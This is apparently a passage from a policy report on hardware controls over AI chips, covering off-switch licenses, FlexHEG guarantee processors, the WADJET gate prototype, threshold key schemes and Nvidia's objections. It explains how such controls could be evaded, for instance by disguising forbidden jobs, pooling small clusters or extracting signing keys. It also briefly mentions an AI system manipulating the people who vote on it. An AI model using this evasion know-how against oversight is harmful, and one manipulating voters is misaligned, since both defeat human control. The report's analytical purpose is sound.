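| | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| What it can refuse | Any use of the chip | Particular workloads, or any use |
| What it must observe | The license and its own remaining allowance | Instructions, data and traffic between GPUs |
| What it reveals to the regulator | How many licenses the owner requests, and how often | Anything from one signed statement to detailed logs |
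| Main physical defense | Thousands of separate locks | A sealed enclosure |
| Main weakness | A design flaw shared by many locks | A single processor to defeat |

The hardware for the off-switch can be simple because people decide elsewhere whether to issue a license. A regulator could refuse one because of an inspector's report or a whistleblower's email, which no chip could evaluate. But a refusal also stops the lab's harmless work on the same GPUs, including any service its customers rely on.

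The regulator also can't use the off-switch to learn what the chips are doing, or even which chips they are. In Petrie's main design, the nonces are random and don't identify a chip, so a licensed lab could submit a smuggler's nonces as its own. The regulator would need to compare the number of requests with the number of GPUs that inspectors had found, or require each GPU to sign its nonces with its identity key.

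FlexHEG could stop the forbidden run without affecting anything else on the GPUs. It could also keep most details private, for instance by confirming only that a model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But the owner has to accept a device that can read everything on the chip, and trust that it reports no more than agreed. The designers therefore want to publish its design and code, though owners would also need a way to check that the finished processor matched the published design.

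Petrie thinks a later version of his blocks could issue permission for specific models or workloads. The blocks would then also have to observe the work, and would lose much of their simplicity.

### Does the chip have to recognize safe work?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes letting chips perform a basic set of safe activities without a license, to limit the harm from an outage at the regulator. Critics could object that this replaces one problem with another, because the chip would then have to recognize which activities are safe.

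A chip may not be able to recognize forbidden jobs reliably. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general method can correctly predict the behavior of every possible program before it runs. A chip could instead use statistical clues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, which means they would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise their work, and an owner could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. Some dangers also aren't visible in the computation at all. For example, a program that searches for security flaws looks the same whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them.

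FlexHEG's designers mostly try to avoid having to identify a program's purpose. One proposal would allow any work on a small cluster with a slow outside connection. The processors would only need to check how many chips the cluster had and how much data left it. But owners could try to combine many small clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronized its machines only once every 38 minutes. The limit on outgoing data would therefore have to be very strict.

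Authorities could also sign a list of safe programs, such as a popular model with its safeguards or a common scientific simulation. The chip would only have to check the signature and confirm that it was running the signed program. Many chips that serve finished models might then never need a license. However, someone would have to review each program before signing it, and a scientist with new code would need a license until then. If a signed model later turned out to be dangerous, the authorities couldn't withdraw their approval from chips whose owners refused updates.

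Petrie and Aarne also suggest that developers declare each operation as they run it and that the guarantee processor check the declarations. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the processor records what a program did instead of predicting what it will do. The regulator still has to define the forbidden activity precisely enough for the processor to find it in the record. That is fairly easy for a limit on total operations and much harder for a ban on dangerous research.

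A cruder solution is to let unlicensed chips run slowly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND researchers have proposed cutting a chip to 1% of its performance when its license expires. The lab's 10,000 GPUs would then do the work of 100. Small jobs could continue, but the lab could still violate the treaty by reaching the strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 290 days.

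The objection is therefore strongest against rules about the purpose of a computation. Chips need only counting, signed lists and limits on cluster size to enforce rules about the amount of computation.

### What researchers have built

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the most complete prototype of this kind, which is very small. The prototype is a gate that lets an AI accelerator run only jobs that a separate authority has approved. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Software normally starts a job by writing 12 values, such as the location of the data and the size of the matrices, to the accelerator's registers. The gate blocks the software's access to those registers. Instead, the authority encrypts the 12 values and a sequence number under a key that the software doesn't have. The gate checks the complete job, makes sure its sequence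 number is higher than any it has accepted before, marks the approval as used and only then writes the values to the registers.

A simulation shows why the gate waits for the whole job before checking it. When the gate checked each value separately, an attacker could combine the beginning of one approved job with the end of another, and the accelerator started an unapproved job in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts. Checking the whole job at once blocked every attempt.

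El-Hadedy ran a small language model 100 times on the real device. The runs required 21,000 approved jobs, and the gate released all of them. It released none of the 12,600 altered jobs or the 2,100 repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved that the gate's release logic behaves correctly for every possible input. The gate added about 10 microseconds to each job, or 0.5 to 1.4% of the accelerator's running time.

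These results show that hardware can block unapproved work from software that is allowed to use the machine, but not that hardware can resist the machine's owner. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes that untrusted software can't reset or reprogram the FPGA. An owner could try both, or extract the gate's secret key and use it to approve its own jobs.

The method would also need changes to work on a data-center GPU. In the measurements described earlier, the serving program vLLM sent the GPU about 41,000 pieces of work per second. A regulator couldn't approve each piece, so each approval would have to cover many pieces. El-Hadedy also describes Graviton, an earlier design in which the GPU itself verifies groups of commands. Its developers emulated the GPU changes in software and reported a slowdown of 17 to 33%.

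For FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, but they give no results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates the main mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". "Requires R&D", the second-lowest step, means that an idea is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype:

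| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Metering of computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |
| Recognizing AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative users, near-term against evasion |

WADJET, which came out seven months later, demonstrates one component such chips could use, but it doesn't change the ratings for the complete designs. Engineers have yet to show that thousands of locks can withstand a laboratory attack, that an enclosure can protect a 1,200-watt chip, or that a guarantee processor can handle a GPU's traffic without much slowdown.

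### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the chip makers started in December 2026, it would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar forecast of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

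FlexHEG's designers hoped to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centers that companies planned to build by 2030. That is now almost certainly too soon for a mechanism inside the chip. A modified network card could be ready sooner, and Petrie and Aarne think two to four years might be enough if it proved easy to integrate. They estimate that an outside research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Even $100 million is about what Anthropic has recently spent on computing every two days, so money is a smaller obstacle than time and getting chip makers to cooperate.

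*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that much of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system during the transition. The unlocked share could fall quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold each year. If that continued and every new chip came with a lock, unlocked chips would make up 43% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. But a lab that kept its 10,000 unlocked GPUs could still use them for a forbidden run, however small their share of the total.

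## Who would hold the authorization keys, and what could go wrong?

Locks on the lab's 10,000 GPUs would shift power from the lab to whoever signs the licenses. If one official held the only key, that official could approve a forbidden run for an ally and let everyone else's licenses expire. The scheme is meant to keep a small group from seizing power with AI, but a single key would be an obvious target for such a group. Petrie leaves open who should sign the licenses for his off-switches, mentioning only domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement as options.

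### Approval by several key holders

The danger shrinks if a license needs signatures from several institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n key holders can approve a license. The chip can check k separate signatures, or the holders can use a threshold signature, in which each has a share of one private key and any k shares together produce a single signature without anyone assembling the whole key. A threshold signature would suit Petrie's small security blocks, which would still have only one signature to check.

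Holders can also block a license by refusing to sign. If two of five refuse, three remain, which is enough in a 3-of-5 scheme but not in a 4-of-5 scheme. In general, the smallest group that can block a license has this many members:

n − k + 1

A higher k makes it harder for a small group to license its own run, but easier for a small group to stop everyone else's. To put rough numbers on this, suppose that people plotting a coup have a 10% chance of gaining control of each holder, and that each holder also has a 10% chance of not responding on a given day. If these chances are independent, five holders give:

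| Signatures required | Holders needed to block | Chance that the plotters can approve a run alone | Chance that too few holders respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four of five keyholders to approve a license, instead of three, makes an illicit approval almost 20 times less likely, but it raises the number of days without new licenses from about three a year to about 30. Licenses that lasted a week would cover owners for most of those days.

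The plotters would gain most if they could license their own chips and refuse to license anyone else's. They would need three key holders to do both in a 3-of-5 scheme and four in a 4-of-5 scheme, so a scheme that requires only a bare majority is the easiest to take over completely. Two holders could still block all new licenses in a 4-of-5 scheme, which might be enough for plotters who already had unlocked chips.

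The chances are probably not independent. If three of the five holders are agencies that answer to the same president, a 3-of-5 scheme offers little more protection against that president than a single key.

Licenses could also require different numbers of signatures for different uses, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for different types of firmware update. For ordinary use, Aarne and Petrie would accept a signature from any one of several major states, so that a chip stops only if all of them refuse. But if the same rule covered large training runs, each state could approve its own forbidden run. For large runs, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers requiring signatures from a majority of governments, or from all of them. A FlexHEG chip could apply both rules because it can determine the size of a run. Petrie's off-switch can't do this, so it would need a single threshold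 for all work.

Nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Its list of open problems includes how to choose the key holders, what to do when one doesn't respond, and how much delay the approvals would add.

### Candidates for the keys

Nvidia would be the simplest keyholder, since it already signs the firmware. But it would have to refuse licenses to its own customers. It must also obey American law, so foreign buyers would probably assume that the US government controlled its keys.

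A single government holding the keys could act quickly on reports from its inspectors and spies. But it could also own the forbidden run itself, or be taken over by the people behind it. Signing its own licenses would then not restrain it, just as attesting its own GPUs to itself does not restrain a lab.

Sharing the keys among several governments makes it harder for any one of them to approve a training run alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after all parties to an agreement had approved it cryptographically, which would give every party a veto. Aarne and Petrie think states that are behind in AI could use it to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. A leading state might call that extortion, and would have to weigh it against the risk of a race without any agreement.

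Aarne and Petrie also consider a voting system in which large states get more votes than small ones, and big multinational companies might negotiate a vote of their own. They expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block new rules alone, because otherwise the others could collude against it. If approval requires k of n votes, they put this number at n − k, but it is actually n − k + 1, because withholding n − k votes still leaves the k needed to approve. Smaller states could share one key as a bloc.

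A domestic scheme could instead divide the keys among institutions that already check one another. Suppose the five holders are a regulator, a court, the legislature, Nvidia and an allied government. A president who controls the regulator and can pressure Nvidia has two keys. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the president needs one more holder to approve or block a run. In a 4-of-5 scheme, the president needs two more to approve a run, but can already stop every other owner's chips by withholding both keys.

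Courts and legislatures are too slow to consider thousands of licenses a day, but they could approve standing rules and let a server sign the routine licenses that follow from them. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a suitable procedure for approving the rules that govern an AI system. Each authorized person has a private key on a USB device, and a set of rules takes effect only when enough people have signed its hash, as with a parliamentary majority. The signed rules can be sent over an insecure connection because the receiving system would detect any change.

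People who had seized control of the police could force judges and legislators to hand over their keys. They would find it harder to get a key held in another country, which is a good reason to include an ally even in a domestic scheme. But the ally would then have some say over the country's own AI projects.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) would give the decision to the people an AI system affects. Supporters and opponents each contribute from a personal budget of a special currency. To score each side, the scheme adds up the square roots of its contributions and squares the total. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 scores 36. The supporters win despite spending less, and the system receives a signed license for a limited amount of computing. This protects against a rich minority, but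 the paper excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms, which are the main reason for restraining large training runs. It also has no solution yet for an AI system that manipulates the people who vote on it.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's objection applies to all these arrangements because it holds even if the key holders mean well. In its August 2025 post, Nvidia lists some uses of its GPUs, including CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars. An attacker who wanted to disable all of these today would have to break into many separate systems. If every GPU needed a license from the same authority, the attacker could attack that authority instead, and each new chip would make it a more valuable target.

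Engineers normally protect important systems with several layers of safeguards so that no single failure can shut everything down, but a mandatory license adds a part whose failure stops the whole system. Nvidia also points out that when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in CPUs, governments and companies worked together to remove them. On this view, it would be strange for a government to order a company to build in a new weakness.

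Nvidia regards the Clipper Chip as proof that central control of keys fails in practice. The US government held copies of the chip's encryption keys so that it could read users' messages, an arrangement called key escrow. Nvidia says this gave adversaries a central point to attack.

Unlike Clipper, which let the government read private messages, an operating license doesn't let anyone read anything. But both schemes require customers to rely on a distant authority to protect its keys and use them fairly, which is a commercial problem.

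Nvidia also had money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the company published the post in both English and Chinese, the week after Chinese officials questioned the company. Nvidia had just cut its revenue forecast by about $8 billion because sales of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had been halted. This explains why Nvidia addressed its security argument to Chinese readers as well, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

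### What the H20 dispute shows about trust

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature, according to the translation of its notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

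Less than two weeks after the denial, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for work related to government or national security.

China has remained reluctant to import Nvidia's chips. In August 2026 it let ByteDance and Tencent bring in a limited number of H200s, a more powerful model, under case-by-case permits. Most of the chips each company had American permission to buy still had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't allowed them in, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026).

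Security fears are probably only part of the explanation, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The H20 dispute still suggests how foreign governments would respond to a real off-switch. The Chinese regulator demanded an explanation from Nvidia because of talk of shutdown technology alone, while Nvidia said that no such feature existed. If the United States held the only keys to a mandatory off-switch, China would have a much stronger reason to keep the chips out of important systems and to build its own chips.

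Foreign buyers may also have less reason to trust Nvidia's assurances than they did in 2025. Nvidia's August post defended optional software that the user controls, but in November 2026 the company made its location tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

### Theft, loss and outages

Designers of licensing schemes have answers to several of these objections, and hidden access is the easiest to address. With an open-source design and audits of finished chips, a Chinese buyer could check for a secret shutdown command without relying on Nvidia's word, but would still know that the chip needed a license.

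Petrie recommends protecting the signing key from theft by dividing control among several parties and keeping the keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign messages without revealing the key. A thief would then have to compromise three holders in a 3-of-5 scheme, or four in a 4-of-5 scheme.

Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips came in 100 batches, a thief who stole the key for one batch could unlock 10,000 chips, which is still enough for a very large run. With 1,000 batches, the thief would get only 1,000 chips. This works only if the keys are stored apart, because someone who broke into a vault with all of them could unlock every chip. The damage from a theft would also be permanent in his main design, because nobody could replace the public key in each chip's wiring.

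An attacker could also destroy the keys, and if no copy survived, every chip would stop for good once its last license ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, although each extra copy gives thieves another target. Splitting the key also helps, because the authority can keep signing after losing two shares in a 3-of-5 scheme, or one share in a 4-of-5 scheme.

Network failures are less serious. Licenses that last for days would outlast most of them, but a lab could then keep computing for longer after a refusal. Petrie suggests that in an emergency, licenses could be sent by satellite or carried on a storage device.

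### Hospitals, critics and competitors

Good key management protects against thieves, saboteurs and broken cables, but not against key holders who deliberately refuse a license and so hurt people who have done nothing wrong.

Many of Nvidia's examples needn't be affected. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialized AI chips, so a law could exempt the GPU built into an MRI scanner. But a hospital might also rent data-center GPUs from a cloud company to analyze its scans. If the regulator refused to renew that company's licenses because of another tenant's forbidden run, the hospital could lose its service too.

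One way to reduce this harm is to let chips always do a baseline of small or pre-approved work without a license. The FlexHEG designers compare this baseline to a bill of rights, but admit that it would be very hard to build. Aarne and Petrie also consider separating chips by purpose. Chips for AI research would need approval from all the key holders, while chips that run finished models for hospitals and other services would follow only the baseline rules. This would protect the hospital if its cloud company used service chips, but the baseline rules would also have to prevent owners from using those chips for research.

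Political abuse is harder to prevent, because the chip responds the same way to an abusive refusal as to a justified one. A government could refuse licenses to a newspaper's cloud provider, or threaten to refuse them to an ally during a trade dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that established AI companies could influence the regulator to keep out competitors, and that control over computing could be used to suppress academic and open-source research. Publishing the chip's design wouldn't reveal these abuses, since they would occur in the decisions about licenses.

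Adding key holders helps as long as their interests differ. For example, five governments might never agree to silence one country's newspapers, but four of them might agree to hold back the fifth's AI industry.

Aarne and Petrie suggest writing limits into the treaty, and into national laws or even constitutions, so that governments may use the mechanism only against real threats to international security. They also argue that governments would adopt such a system only if they believed AI was about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that such governments would impose some kind of control anyway. FlexHEG could make that control more private and let several countries share it. This is a reasonable reply to people who expect the alternative to be no control at all, but it is less convincing about off-switches. Without them, a government would have to use inspectors and courts, which would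 make it harder to shut down thousands of opponents' chips at once. Legal limits also offer little protection against people who are already breaking the constitution.

### Common rules or individual permission

The FlexHEG designers try to limit abuse by distinguishing rules from what they call discretionary enforcement. A rule is normally the same for every chip. For example, all chips might refuse to take part in a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Discretionary enforcement lets an authority decide about each owner or device, for example by issuing operating licenses.

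If the same rules apply to every lab, whoever writes them can't easily single out an opponent, because tightening a limit for one lab tightens it for all. Discretion lets the authority act on what it learns from audits and whistleblowers, but it also lets the authority punish a critic and call it a safety decision.

Some mechanisms fall in between. A chip might work only if it is close enough to an approved landmark server. The server's owner could then decide where chips may operate, but couldn't treat chips in the same area differently if their signals were anonymous. In another FlexHEG proposal, two rival labs or states each lock their own chips to the same rules for a fixed period, which neither can end early. They would have to renew some time before the period expired, so that each side had warning if the other planned to leave.

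Rules that apply to everyone can still be unfair. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down one type of chip, which hurts the one country that uses it. Their basic scheme therefore requires every key holder to approve a change to the rules. This protects the holders from each other, but a new restriction cannot take effect until the holder least worried about the danger approves it.

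The key holders could also fail to agree on the next version of the FlexHEG firmware. Because the firmware expires, every chip would then lock down. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable its rivals' chips.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current version. But if one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data center. If there were three holders and an extension needed two signatures, any two holders could block it together and make demands of the third. To prevent secret extensions, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each holder's key in a tamper-resistant processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

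A scheme could also combine the two approaches by letting anyone do work below 10²⁶ operations without a license and requiring approval from four of five key holders for larger runs. The holders would then have no power over hospitals, newspapers or most companies, but they would still have discretion over the few labs able to train the largest models. Those labs would have good reason to try to influence who holds the keys.
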